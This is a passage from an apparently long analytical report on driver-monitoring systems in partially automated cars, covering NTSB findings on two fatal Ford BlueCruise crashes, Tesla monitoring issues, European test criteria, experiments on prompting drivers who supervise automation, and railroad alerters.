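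That could plausibly happen in several ways. Some drivers told NBC News that they had evaded the camera by wearing sunglasses or covering it, according to Raja Krishnamoorthi's office (2026), in *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel*. SlashGear writes that the weight of a resting hand is enough to pass the torque check. In the 2020 Model 3 it often was not, since drivers with a hand on the wheel still got many alerts, but a limp hand may sometimes turn the wheel far enough. Tesla has also been reducing how often it prompts drivers. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that version 14.3.3 of the software nags them less.

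Krishnamoorthi also objected to the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", which Teslas reportedly began showing drivers after a 2025 update. The message recommends the automation to drivers whose detected drowsiness makes them less fit to supervise it. In the letter, he asked NHTSA how well the cabin camera works when a driver wears sunglasses or a hat or blocks the lens, and requested an answer by 30 September. A decision on the 2024 query would not settle the matter, because NHTSA expressly excluded Full Self-Driving from that query.

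## Ford BlueCruise's camera-based alerts

Ford's BlueCruise is a partial driving automation system with a hands-free mode for certain mapped highways. In this mode the driver applies no torque to the steering wheel, so Ford uses a camera to check where the driver is looking. Ford had to decide how long a look at the road should count as paying attention, and its choice mattered in a fatal crash in February 2024.

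The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot impose rules, examined that crash and another fatal crash that happened eight days later. Its investigators recovered driver monitoring data from both cars, so the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) can show when the alerts came and what the drivers did next.

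### How the camera triggers an alert

Both crashes involved a 2022 Mustang Mach-E, which has a driver-facing camera on top of the steering column. Software estimates the direction of the driver's gaze from the eyes and head position, then assigns it to a zone such as the windshield, the instrument cluster, the central touchscreen, a side window or a footwell. It classifies the driver as attentive only when the gaze is in the windshield zone.

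The estimate can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees. For a driver whose eyes are 36 inches from the lower edge of the windshield zone, the error at that edge is

$$36\ \text{in} \times \tan 4.1^\circ \approx 2.6\ \text{in}$$

so the system can mistake a glance at the top of the dashboard for a glance at the road. A gaze direction also says nothing about distance. A phone at arm's length and a truck 200 metres ahead can lie on the same line.

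An alert sequence starts when the driver has looked away from the road continuously for five seconds.

| Time looking away | If the driver is looking at the instruments | If the driver is looking elsewhere off the road |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | A message in the instrument cluster | The message and a chime |
| 8 seconds | The message and a chime | Increasingly urgent alerts |
| Later | A continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel | The same |
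| Fallback action | The car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a stop if it cannot detect the lane lines | The same |

The first sound therefore comes after eight seconds at the latest. At 70 miles per hour, the car travels 250 metres in that time, compared with about 470 metres during the full silent phase of Tesla's 2020 sequence. Drivers who look away from the road at anything except the instruments hear the chime with the first message.

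Ford had evidence that drivers can easily miss a purely visual first alert. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* reports that in a 2018 Ford study, more than 40 people drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system. Eighty percent missed the flashing green light that was the first signal to take the wheel, though they noticed later warnings. In a 2019 study of Ford's own prototype, 10% of drivers did not respond to the first prompts when Ford simulated an event that required them to take over. General Motors told the newspaper that the 2018 results do not reflect its current system, and Ford said that it had refined its graphics and messages before launch. Both studies tested requests to take over rather than prompts to watch the road, but the results support adding a sound early.

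The reset is much weaker than the rest of the sequence, because the five-second timer restarts whenever the system detects the driver looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds. Ford told the NTSB that a driver who was looking as far from the road as the floor when the chime sounded must look up for longer, but described such cases as atypical.

A driver who knew these thresholds could look away for just under five seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat the cycle without ever triggering an alert. The share of time spent looking away would be

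$$\frac{5}{5 + 0.2} \approx 96\%$$

In an hour of driving, that leaves about two minutes and 20 seconds of looking at the road, split across nearly 700 glances. Few people would drive like this on purpose, and the calculation shows only how much inattention the rule permits. But a driver following directions on a screen can fall into a milder version of this pattern without trying to evade the alerts.

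### San Antonio: two alerts in the last half-minute

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a man was driving a Ford from San Antonio to Houston at about 75 miles per hour, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. On a straight, lit stretch of Interstate 10, the car hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in its lane. The Ford did not brake or swerve before the crash, which killed the Honda's driver.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
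|---|---|
| 29 | A message and chime told the driver to look at the road |
| 12 | The Honda came within his line of sight |
| 8 | A second message and chime |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | He looked at the central touchscreen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | He looked at the road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | He looked at the touchscreen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | He looked at the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | He looked at the touchscreen |
| 0.2 to 0 | He looked at the road |

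The second alert was correct and came in time. When it sounded, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and had been in view for about four seconds. A driver who looked up at the chime and kept looking would have had eight seconds to notice that the Honda was not moving. A Chevrolet driver who came upon the Honda shortly before had managed to change lanes around it.

The Ford driver presumably looked up, because the alert did not escalate. But within three seconds he was looking at the touchscreen again, which was probably showing directions to a charging station. He later told Ford that he might have glanced at the screen but was definitely paying attention to the road, and that he did not recall any alerts. He had also cooperated with two prompts earlier in the trip, putting his hands on the wheel within two seconds each time.

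During the last five seconds, the driver watched the road for a total of one second. (The NTSB report also gives a total of at most 0.4 seconds, which does not match its list of glances.) Each look at the road restarted the timer, and the system classed him as attentive with medium to high confidence. None of his looks at the touchscreen exceeded two seconds, NHTSA's recommended maximum for in-car devices, so a limit on single glances would have missed this pattern even if Ford had set it at two seconds instead of five.

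A glance of 0.2 or 0.4 seconds at the road is weak evidence that a driver has checked it. The NTSB cites laboratory work by Wolfe and colleagues in which people could detect a sudden hazard in driving footage with 80% accuracy after seeing it for a quarter to half a second, but half of those scenes contained a hazard. When Kosovicheva and colleagues put hazards in only 1% of scenes, people missed 57% of them. Drivers on an almost empty highway at night have even less reason to expect a stopped car.

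He would also have needed time to react. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard that appeared after they looked up, compared with 1.5 seconds for those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds. With similar reaction times, the San Antonio driver could have begun to brake or swerve about two seconds before impact if he had recognised the Honda in the glance that began at 3.6 seconds. If he had recognised it in the next glance, he would have reacted at about the moment of the collision.

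The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It added the four seconds he spent looking away at the end to the five or eight seconds of looking away that must have preceded each alert. But most of the look away that triggered the first alert came more than 30 seconds before impact, so the total covers a slightly longer period. He may also have looked away at other times between the alerts.

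### Philadelphia: eyes forward, apparently on a phone

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman using hands-free BlueCruise drove through a work zone on Interstate 95 at about 72 miles per hour, 27 over the limit. Her Ford hit a Hyundai Elantra that had stopped behind a disabled Toyota Prius. The drivers of both stationary cars died. Again, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the collision.

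The driver received only one alert in the minute before the crash. It came 26 seconds before impact, after she had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. Three seconds later, the system recorded her eyes on the road. For the last five seconds before impact, it recorded her gaze as on the windshield and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But a still image from the camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her forearms resting on the steering wheel and her left hand around a dark, straight-edged object that resembles a phone.

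In November 2024, investigators at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, tested whether a phone could have caused the system to misjudge where the driver was looking. They sat a driver in a parked Mach-E, matched his position to the image and had him look at several marked points while they read off the zones that the system assigned. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel without a phone there, the system correctly registered a look at the instruments. When he looked at a phone held in the same place, either upright or sideways, the system registered a look through the windshield. The camera sits below the rim of the wheel and points at the driver's face, so the phone was out of its view.

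The NTSB concludes that Ford's system would have let the driver use her phone without triggering an alert, and thinks she probably held it where she did to avoid one. The test supports the first conclusion well, although the stand-in was three inches taller. The evidence for her motive is weaker because investigators could not interview her or examine her phone, and her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash. If she did raise the phone because of the earlier chime, the alert changed where she held it but did not return her attention to the road.

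She also had little time to see the Elantra. At her speed it was in view for about five seconds at most, and a car that swerved around it ahead of her may have hidden it for part of that time. At the 45 mph limit she would have had nearly eight seconds. Even if the camera had recognised the phone, a timer that allows five seconds of looking away would have been no help once the Elantra was visible, so any useful prompt had to come earlier.

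### Why the cars did not warn of the obstacle

The drivers got almost no help from condition alarms. In Philadelphia the car requested a forward collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, and automatic braking did not activate in either crash. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current camera and radar systems to detect a stationary car with enough certainty to brake for it at high speed in the dark. The cruise control also does not slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 miles per hour. Ford chose this limit because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and needless braking endangers the traffic behind.

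Ford faced the same false-alarm problem and accepted some missed dangers to avoid a large number of false alarms. That is reasonable as long as somebody else is watching for the dangers the system misses. But Ford left the driver as the main protection against a stopped car at highway speed, while letting the driver look away for five seconds at a time, during which a car at 75 miles per hour travels 168 metres.

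### Alcohol and Ford's reply

The Philadelphia driver had been drinking. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, based on a hospital test three and a half hours later. That is around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired. A laboratory also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, in her blood. The Mach-E's camera system cannot detect impairment, since Ford designed it only to detect distraction. An impaired driver might have failed to react even if she had been watching the road, so it is unclear from this crash how much of her failure to react was due to the phone.

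In the San Antonio crash, the driver of the stationary Honda was drunk, with a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit. Police saw no signs of intoxication in the Ford's driver, and the NTSB ruled out his being intoxicated as a factor. His crash is therefore the better evidence about the alerts.

Ford spokesperson Amy Mast said the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to ArcaMax. She called alcohol impairment a key factor in the crashes and said Ford would seriously consider the recommendations. According to Shepardson, Ford said more narrowly, and more accurately, that the Mach-E driver was impaired in one of the two crashes.

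The remark about defects is compatible with the NTSB's findings on the monitoring system but does not address them. The timer and the gaze zones appear to have worked as Ford intended. The investigators object to the design, which counts a 0.2-second glance as attention. CBT News adds that the board thought the crashes would have happened even with an updated version of BlueCruise.

### The remedies that the NTSB proposes

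The NTSB asked Ford to make three changes to the driver monitoring systems in its new vehicles, and asked NHTSA to require the same of all new cars with partial automation:

- The system should warn drivers about short looks away that add up over a longer period.
- It should distinguish a look at the road from a look at an object in front of the road, such as a phone.
- It should time the first alert and the later ones to keep the driver's eyes off the road for as little time as possible, and each should use more than one sense.

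The recommendations include no numbers and do not explicitly call for a longer look at the road before the timer resets, although the report criticises letting a short look reset it. This omission could matter in a case like San Antonio, where the driver received two alerts 21 seconds apart and went back to the touchscreen after both. Counting his short looks would probably have triggered another alert, but he could have answered that one with a glance too. An alert that continued until he had watched the road for two full seconds would have required a longer look while the Honda was in plain view.

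Recognising a phone is harder because the camera has no view of the space above the steering wheel. Carmakers could add a second camera or move the existing one. They could also infer phone use from hand position and eye-movement patterns, but this risks wrongly prompting attentive drivers.

The NTSB does not expect monitoring alone to solve the problem. It considers designing the automation to keep drivers involved a stronger approach, and cites work by Fuchs and colleagues on systems that share the steering with the driver. These systems hold the lane less precisely, and drivers rely on them less because they can feel the imprecision. This benefit requires hands on the wheel, so it is not available in the hands-free mode that both drivers were using.

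### Cameras compared with torque sensors

BlueCruise allows a direct comparison of the two methods because it also has a hands-on mode, which monitors steering torque as well as gaze. The first torque prompt is purely visual and comes after 15 seconds without steering input, three times as long as the limit for looking away.

A camera measures something closer to attention than a steering-wheel torque sensor does. In a fatal 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, a Tesla driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected torque on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. Those figures are weak evidence of where he was looking. In San Antonio, investigators could use camera data to reconstruct the driver's inattention glance by glance. The car had enough information to recognise the problem, but under Ford's rule it discarded that information every time the driver looked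 up.

The two sensors also fail in different ways. Tesla's torque sensor often prompted drivers because they held the wheel too steadily. A camera avoids that problem, but dark glasses can defeat it, and it can mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road. Using both sensors, as Ford does in its hands-on mode, avoids some of these failures. The NTSB considers the combination an improvement on a torque sensor alone.

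Crash counts do not show which method is safer. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes with partial automation to NHTSA, and Ford reported 35. But Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, which was the source for 83% of its reports, while Ford's data programmes do not transmit whether an airbag has deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. The two fleets also differ in size and in how much people use the automation. Ford told The Wall Street Journal that BlueCruise had covered more than half a billion miles safely, but a crash rate cannot be calculated without a complete count of crashes.

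### What European and American tests require

The European Union has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The warnings must be based on the driver's gaze and work both in ordinary driving and under partial automation. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, sets more detailed criteria for its top scores. The NTSB compares the Mach-E with the October 2025 version of these criteria.

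| | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected, including 10 seconds in total within any 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset the clock | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the wheel | Missed at the top of the wheel | Detected at 9 to 11 and 1 to 3 o'clock |

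How strict the ten-second limit is depends on what the two-second look resets. Suppose that it clears the running total, and that shorter looks still break up a long one. A driver could then look away for just under ten seconds in four glances, with three looks of 0.2 seconds between them, and finish with two seconds on the road. The share of time looking away would be

$$\frac{10}{10 + 3 \times 0.2 + 2} \approx 79\%$$

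If the ten seconds count within every 30-second period, whatever the driver does in between, the limit is one-third. Both limits are stricter than Ford's 96%, but only the one-third limit would keep a driver watching the road most of the time.

In San Antonio, the driver's two long looks away would have totaled ten seconds within a 30-second window at about the time of the second alert, eight seconds before impact, so the total alone would have warned him no earlier than the car did. The three-second limit would have triggered the second alert at least two seconds sooner, and the longer reset would have prevented his brief glances at the road from clearing the record of his looks away.

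Euro NCAP's phone positions may not cover the Philadelphia case either. The test places the phone to the left and right of the top of the wheel, at the highest point below the driver's view through the windshield. The object in the Philadelphia image was apparently at the top of the wheel and in line with the road, so a car could pass the test and still fail to detect a phone held there.

The United States has no comparable federal standard. In March 2024, IIHS published a test for partial automation that covers the accuracy of eye and head tracking. Its testers also have a driver hold a rectangular object in place of a phone, and they hang a weight on the wheel to try to defeat the hands-on check. The ratings can influence carmakers and buyers but are not binding. In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA and the engineering body SAE International to develop performance standards together. According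 to NHTSA, SAE showed no interest. NHTSA has continued the research alone and presented some first results in November 2025.

### Official action on BlueCruise

NHTSA had opened its own investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024, soon after the two crashes, and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. In a June 2025 letter to Ford, NHTSA (2025) said it knew of four frontal collisions involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise, two of them fatal, and asked for more information about the system. The agency has also received over 2,000 reports from drivers of problems with BlueCruise or Ford's other driver assistance features, according to The Wall Street Journal. Ford says roughly three dozen of these involved crashes, nine of them with hands-free BlueCruise.

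CBT News reports that when the NTSB presented its findings on 31 March 2026, NHTSA said it had three BlueCruise investigations pending and would review the recommendations. Ford committed only to considering them. The NTSB's request covers only new vehicles, so even if Ford accepts the recommendations in full, cars already on the road could keep the 0.2-second reset unless Ford chooses to update them.

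## Experiments on prompting drivers who supervise automation

On a test track or in a simulator, researchers can vary the prompts and then stage a hazard for every driver. Crash investigations cannot show how the same drivers would have reacted with different prompts, or with none. Most of the experiments found that prompts make drivers look at the road more. It is much less clear whether drivers then handle a hazard better. In one experiment, more than a quarter of the prompted drivers ran into an obstacle they were looking at.

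### Reminders that worked and drivers who still crashed

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 Volvo employees who did not work on driving automation supervised a self-steering Volvo on a Swedish test track. The car followed another car for half an hour at up to 70 kilometres an hour, with no other traffic. Special software kept its lane position and following distance almost perfect. Then the lead car swerved around a stationary obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, about three seconds before the test car reached it. Drivers could also have glimpsed the obstacle more than ten seconds ahead, before the lead car hid it again.

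Thirty of the drivers had no reminders and only a brief instruction to supervise the car. More than a third of them took their eyes off the road for over eight seconds at a stretch. The longest look away lasted nearly 40 seconds, and one driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other 76 drivers received reminders. In one group of 16, a message appeared after the driver had looked away for 3.4 seconds, or mostly away for 12 seconds. After seven seconds, the icon turned red and the car slowed gently. A researcher in the back seat watched the driver's face on video and triggered the reminders, so they did not depend on an imperfect gaze camera. The sequence reset when the driver looked at the road for two seconds, ten times as long as Ford's BlueCruise requires.

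The remaining 60 had a similar sequence with added sounds. They had also taken a half-hour class on the car's limitations, which covered an obstacle that the car fails to detect and the driver has to avoid. Half of this group also got reminders to hold the wheel, which began after five seconds with hands off it and added a sound after ten.

Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers who received reminders had their eyes on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% for drivers who didn't. None of the 16 drivers in the smaller group looked away for more than eight seconds. But these drivers had also received fuller instructions than the first 30, so the reminders may not explain the whole difference.

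Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle.

| Reminders | Instruction | Obstacle | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes on road | Two-page manual | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Eyes on road | Class | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Eyes on road | Class | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Eyes on road and hands on wheel | Class | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Eyes on road and hands on wheel | Class | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |

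None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Nine of the 30 drivers with hands-on-wheel reminders crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who took the same class but had only the other kind of reminder. A moderate effect in either direction could go undetected in groups this small.

The experiment had no suitable comparison group, so these figures do not show that the reminders failed to prevent crashes. For the 30 drivers without reminders, the car braked by itself two seconds before the obstacle, earlier than most of the other drivers began to steer. Nobody knows how many of those 30 would have crashed if the car had not braked. The reminders may have prevented many collisions even though 21 still happened.

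### Did the drivers expect the car to act?

Victor and colleagues argue that the drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but wrongly predicted that the car would deal with it. "I thought that the car would brake or stop," one of them explained. They had come to expect this after half an hour of faultless driving, despite what they had learned from the manual or the class. When asked afterwards how much they had trusted the car to handle the situation, those who crashed gave an average rating of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for the others.

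The best support for this account comes from a second analysis of the same 76 drivers. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used the videos to time each driver's first sign of surprise, first touch of the wheel and first steering movement. They compared drivers who reported high trust with those who reported low trust, leaving out four in the middle.

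| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 46 | 26 |
| Crashed | 21 | 0 |
| First sign of surprise (median) | 7.6 s before the obstacle | 7.3 s |
| Hands on wheel, if off it earlier (median) | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Steering (median) | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |

Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, so the trusting drivers were apparently no slower to notice that something was wrong. But they waited longer before responding, as people would if they were waiting for the car to act. A third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, and none of them braked.

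Of the other possible causes of the crashes, the easiest to rule out is that drivers took too long to get their hands on the wheel. Of the 30 drivers whom the car reminded to hold the wheel, 28 were already holding it well before the obstacle, yet they started to steer no earlier than drivers who were not required to hold it. The medians were 1.3 and 1.6 seconds before the obstacle, a difference that chance could easily produce.

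Inattention is harder to dismiss. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, but among the 60 who took the class, 38% of those who crashed had looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. Another analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half-hour. Drivers who responded slowly to the reminders were also more likely to crash. As in Jenkins's light-flash experiment, response speed was more informative than whether people responded.

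People can also look at something without noticing it. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not perceived the obstacle until the lead car swerved, although they had looked towards it earlier. Victor and colleagues think it more likely that drivers crashed because they wrongly expected their car to brake, but the experiment cannot separate that explanation from a failure to notice. A driver who first noticed the bag with three seconds to go had little time to discover that the car would not brake.

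The trust ratings have a weakness too, since drivers gave them after the event, and someone who has just failed to react may blame trust in hindsight. High trust was not enough to cause a crash, because 25 of the 46 trusting drivers avoided the obstacle. Those 25 tended to show surprise earlier than the trusting drivers who crashed ($p = 0.028$, above the study's strict threshold of 0.01), so whether drivers crashed probably depended on noticing the problem as well as on what they expected.

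Finally, some drivers may have trusted the experimental setup, more than the car, to keep them safe. Two staff members were on board, one of them a safety driver, and the obstacles were soft. Some participants said that hitting one would probably not have been dangerous, and two of the five who crashed in the smaller group had decided not to intervene. They might well have taken the wheel on a public road.

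A mistaken expectation remains the best explanation of why drivers who had seen the obstacle reacted so late, though earlier inattention probably contributed. This limits what an engagement prompt can do, because drivers need to watch but can do so without being ready to act.

One failure of the automation was not enough to correct the expectation. For the 16 drivers in the smaller group, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive. Six of them did nothing, and 15 minutes later five drivers hit the garbage bag. But when a driver did not react to the drift, the car eventually steered itself back, which could have taught the driver that there was no need to intervene.

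### How soon to prompt, and how often

A set of NHTSA-funded test-track experiments compared earlier prompts with later ones, which the Swedish experiments had not done. Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, had 56 people supervise a partially automated car for three one-hour sessions. An experimenter handed them cards with tasks to do on a tablet, such as sending an email or looking up a fact online. Some drivers got a prompt after two seconds of inattention, some after seven, and some never. Each prompt began with a light, then added a seat vibration after five seconds and a sound after another five.

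Drivers prompted after two seconds watched the road the most over the whole experiment. Their attention did not rise after each prompt, presumably because it had not fallen far. The attention of drivers prompted after seven seconds did rise after the prompts, but from a very low level, and some of these drivers would probably have looked up soon anyway.

Drivers also took longer to respond to the prompts as the three hours went on, and some ignored the light and reacted only when the seat vibrated. In *The Effects of a Driver Monitoring System on Drivers' Trust*, a thesis based on the same 56 drivers, Vasquez (2015) reports that a few ignored even the final stage to finish their task. The experimenter had asked them to do these tasks, so they may have felt more pressure to continue than someone texting by choice. It is also unclear how well the drivers understood the prompts. Blanco and colleagues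 write that the drivers knew what to do but not why the prompts came, while Vasquez writes that nobody had told them how to respond.

The experimenter tested whether the prompts prepared drivers for a real problem by secretly making the car drift out of its lane while the driver was busy with a task. In one session the drift came without any alert, and the prompts stayed off until the drift was over. Vasquez compared how the three groups coped.

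| | No prompts | Prompts after 2 s | Prompts after 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per hour | 0 | 223 | 64 |
| Looked up during the drift | 41% | 44% | 80% |
| Took the wheel | 35% | 44% | 70% |
| Car left the lane | 100% | 88% | 85% |

The thesis describes drivers in the seven-second group as over five times more likely to react than those without prompts. This is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities:

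$$\frac{0.80/0.20}{0.412/0.588} \approx 5.7$$

The probability of looking up was about twice as high for prompted drivers. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.3 to 24.6, so the true effect could be small or very large. The groups did not differ significantly in taking the wheel or leaving the lane. A drifting car left its lane within about three seconds, so most drivers who looked up did so too late to prevent it. Still, this is some of the better evidence that prompts can help people notice a failure when no alarm sounds.

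The two-second group watched the road the most but did hardly better than the drivers who got no prompts. They got a prompt every 16 seconds on average, and Vasquez suggests that they had either become used to the prompts or come to depend on them to decide when to look up. If they depended on the prompts, they were taking the absence of one as a sign that nothing was wrong, which was misleading during the drift.

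False prompts are another possible cause. About 44% of all prompts were false, meaning that they came when the driver was already attentive or escalated after the driver had looked up. Before the drift, drivers in the two-second group had received an average of 76 prompts, 36 of them false, and drivers in the seven-second group had received 20, 8 of them false. The proportion of false prompts was similar in both groups, so if the prompts themselves caused the poor result, their number is a more likely reason than their accuracy. But the difference between the two prompted groups could be due to chance. The experiment gives reason to doubt that more prompting is always better, but it does not establish that seven seconds is a better limit than two.

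A condition alarm worked far better than either prompt. In another session, the light and the seat vibration came on when the car began to drift. Only one of 54 drivers then had to be told to take the wheel, compared with 23 of 49 when there was no alert. Drivers with the alert took control in 2.4 seconds on average. Drivers without it averaged 4.4 seconds, but that figure excludes those who had to be told, so it understates how slowly the group responded. Nearly all the drivers in the prompted groups responded to the alert, even though it felt the same as the prompts they had been getting all along.

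The alert was so well timed only because the experimenter had caused the fault. A real car can sound an alarm only for a danger it has detected, so alarms were little help in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes. Engagement prompts are meant to cover the dangers a car fails to detect, which makes their weaker results more important.

### Which sense to alert, and how urgently

Blanco and colleagues also tested different forms of alert, with 25 other drivers who had to take back control 18 times in 90 minutes. They took an average of 4.8 seconds when the alert was only a light and 1.3 seconds when the seat also vibrated. Drivers sometimes missed a yellow cautionary light. When the seat vibrated as well, they took back control as quickly after a cautionary alert as after an urgent one, so adding vibration seems to have mattered more than adding urgency. This suggests that in a sequence like Tesla's,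 which begins silently, adding a sound or vibration to the early stages matters more than making the late stages alarming.

A third experiment, again with 25 drivers, used a car that simulated a higher level of automation, in which drivers may stop watching the road until the car asks them to take over. Drivers took control in 2.3 seconds when the first alert demanded it immediately, but in 17 seconds when the sequence started with a polite message and a countdown. All of them acted before the third of the four stages. The slower response doesn't show inattention, because the opening message asked them only to prepare, but it confirms that a mild opening leads to a slow response. That delay is harmless when the car has time to spare but dangerous if an obstacle is three seconds away.

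### Warnings over weeks of commuting

A three-hour track session shows little about drivers' habits. In a longer study, researchers lent partially automated cars from Tesla, Volvo, Nissan and Cadillac to 30 commuters around Salt Lake City for six to eight weeks. None of the commuters had used such a system before. Cameras recorded each commute. On one randomly chosen day a week, the drivers had to leave the automation off, which gave the researchers a comparison that the month-long Tesla study lacked.

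Among drivers who received attention warnings, the rate ranged from about one every half hour to nearly two a minute. It rose significantly over the weeks, although drivers did not use the automation more often. The researchers conclude that people changed how they attended to driving as they grew comfortable with the system. The rise matches what happened among new Autopilot users and extends the pattern to a mixed group of cars. However, the warnings came mostly from torque sensors, so they are weak evidence of where drivers were looking.

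Some of the inattention that builds up over a month may come from familiarity with the car and not from the automation or its reminders. Drivers handled their phones more as the weeks passed, whether or not the automation was on. When they could choose whether to use the automation, they did more unrelated tasks with it on than while driving manually. But on the days when they had to drive manually, their overall rate of such tasks was not significantly lower than with automation. People may switch the automation on in easy conditions, where they would have picked up the phone anyway.

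The study did not vary the warnings, so it cannot show whether they slowed or sped up these changes. The researchers analysed only daytime motorway commutes, and just 12 of the 30 drivers supplied video for the eighth week.

### Sharing the driving instead of prompting

If supervising is the problem, designers could reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the automation steps in when their attention lapses. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues tested this in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (2020), with 91 students in a desktop driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. All of them also did a visual memory task on a laptop beside the screen. Some supervised the automation, with or without a hand on the wheel, and others drove without help. The rest drove with a backup that took over when an eye tracker found them distracted. Two of the backup's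 four versions took over only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something.

Each drive lasted under three minutes and included two obstacles that the automation could not detect, first a fallen tree and then a stalled motorcycle. Students who supervised the automation were classed as visually distracted about 75% of the time, compared with 54% for those with the backup and 53% for those driving unaided. Of the 13 students who supervised with their hands off the wheel, 10 did nothing about the tree.

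Only 2 of the 13 drivers with a hand on the wheel did nothing, which seems to contradict the Swedish result. But the Delft team counted any steering or braking as a response, whether or not it would have avoided the tree, and a resting hand can easily produce a small movement. The Swedish measure, whether the car hit the obstacle, is more relevant to safety. When the motorcycle appeared later, the two groups did equally well, with two failures each.

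Cars with the backup hit the obstacle in 45 of 102 encounters, while students who drove unaided never hit it. In 19 of those collisions, the student was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation. Another 18 came from system malfunctions. The backup looks safer than supervision if one counts failures to notice or respond to a hazard, which occurred in 3 of the 102 encounters with the backup and 16 of 52 with supervision.

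A programming error explains part of this. The backup returned control only after the driver had looked at the road for four seconds, twice as long as intended, and the motorcycle appeared about two seconds ahead. Cabrall and colleagues caution that only the relative differences between groups are meaningful. They also report that the backup kept students on the road better than unaided driving did, but the difference, 4% of the time off the road against 7%, was not significant ($p = 0.068$). Their experiment supports the idea that people stay more attentive when driving than when supervising, but it does not show that this backup was safe. It also shows that a system that takes control can withhold it from a driver who is paying attention, a risk that prompts do not carry.

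Shared steering is a less drastic alternative, in which the car helps to hold the lane while the driver keeps steering, and the assistance stays on when the driver turns the wheel. Victor and colleagues recommend this approach if the automation relies on the driver at all, because it leaves less doubt about who is in charge. Pipkorn and colleagues add that drivers whose hands are already on the wheel might correct by reflex if the car suddenly steers the wrong way, a benefit that tests with an obstacle straight ahead could not show.

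Neither team tested shared steering. The closest evidence they offer is an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green, in which drivers who ignored visual reminders had to put their hands on the wheel. More of them corrected an unannounced lane drift. This was still a form of prompting, which escalated from visual reminders to physical involvement.

An IIHS survey also offers some support for shared steering. Drivers whose cars let them steer along with the automation were less likely to say they would take their hands off the wheel. But people often misjudge their own habits or describe them as better than they are, and drivers who like to steer may have bought cars that allow it. Even if the answers were accurate, they wouldn't show whether these drivers would brake for an obstacle that the car had missed.

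## Alertness checks on trains and ships

Railroads and shipping companies had to deal with inattentive operators long before carmakers did. Someone driving a freight train or keeping watch on a ship's bridge can go for minutes without touching a control, often at night and after irregular sleep. An alertness check therefore has to catch people who doze off as well as people who look away. Trains and ships also have better fallbacks than cars when the operator doesn't respond, because a train that brakes by itself stays on its rails and a ship's alarm can wake the captain. Still, train drivers have responded to the check as required and then driven past a stop signal.

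### How a locomotive alerter works

American railroads call the driver of a train an engineer, and the device that checks on the engineer an alerter. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015), a notice from the US railroad regulator (FRA), describes the general design. The alerter on a Norfolk Southern locomotive that crashed in 1990 worked as follows:

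- A timer started at the engineer's last control action. It ran for 60 seconds at speeds between 3 and 40 mph. Above 40 mph it ran for 2,400 seconds divided by the speed in mph.
- A light then flashed faster and faster for about 10 seconds.
- A whistle sounded for another 10 seconds.
- Air bled from a valve for 7 to 10 seconds, after which the brakes came on.

The engineer could restart the timer at any point by touching a reset button or using the throttle, brakes, horn, bell or certain other controls.

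The formula for higher speeds keeps the distance between prompts constant. At a speed of $v$ mph, the train covers

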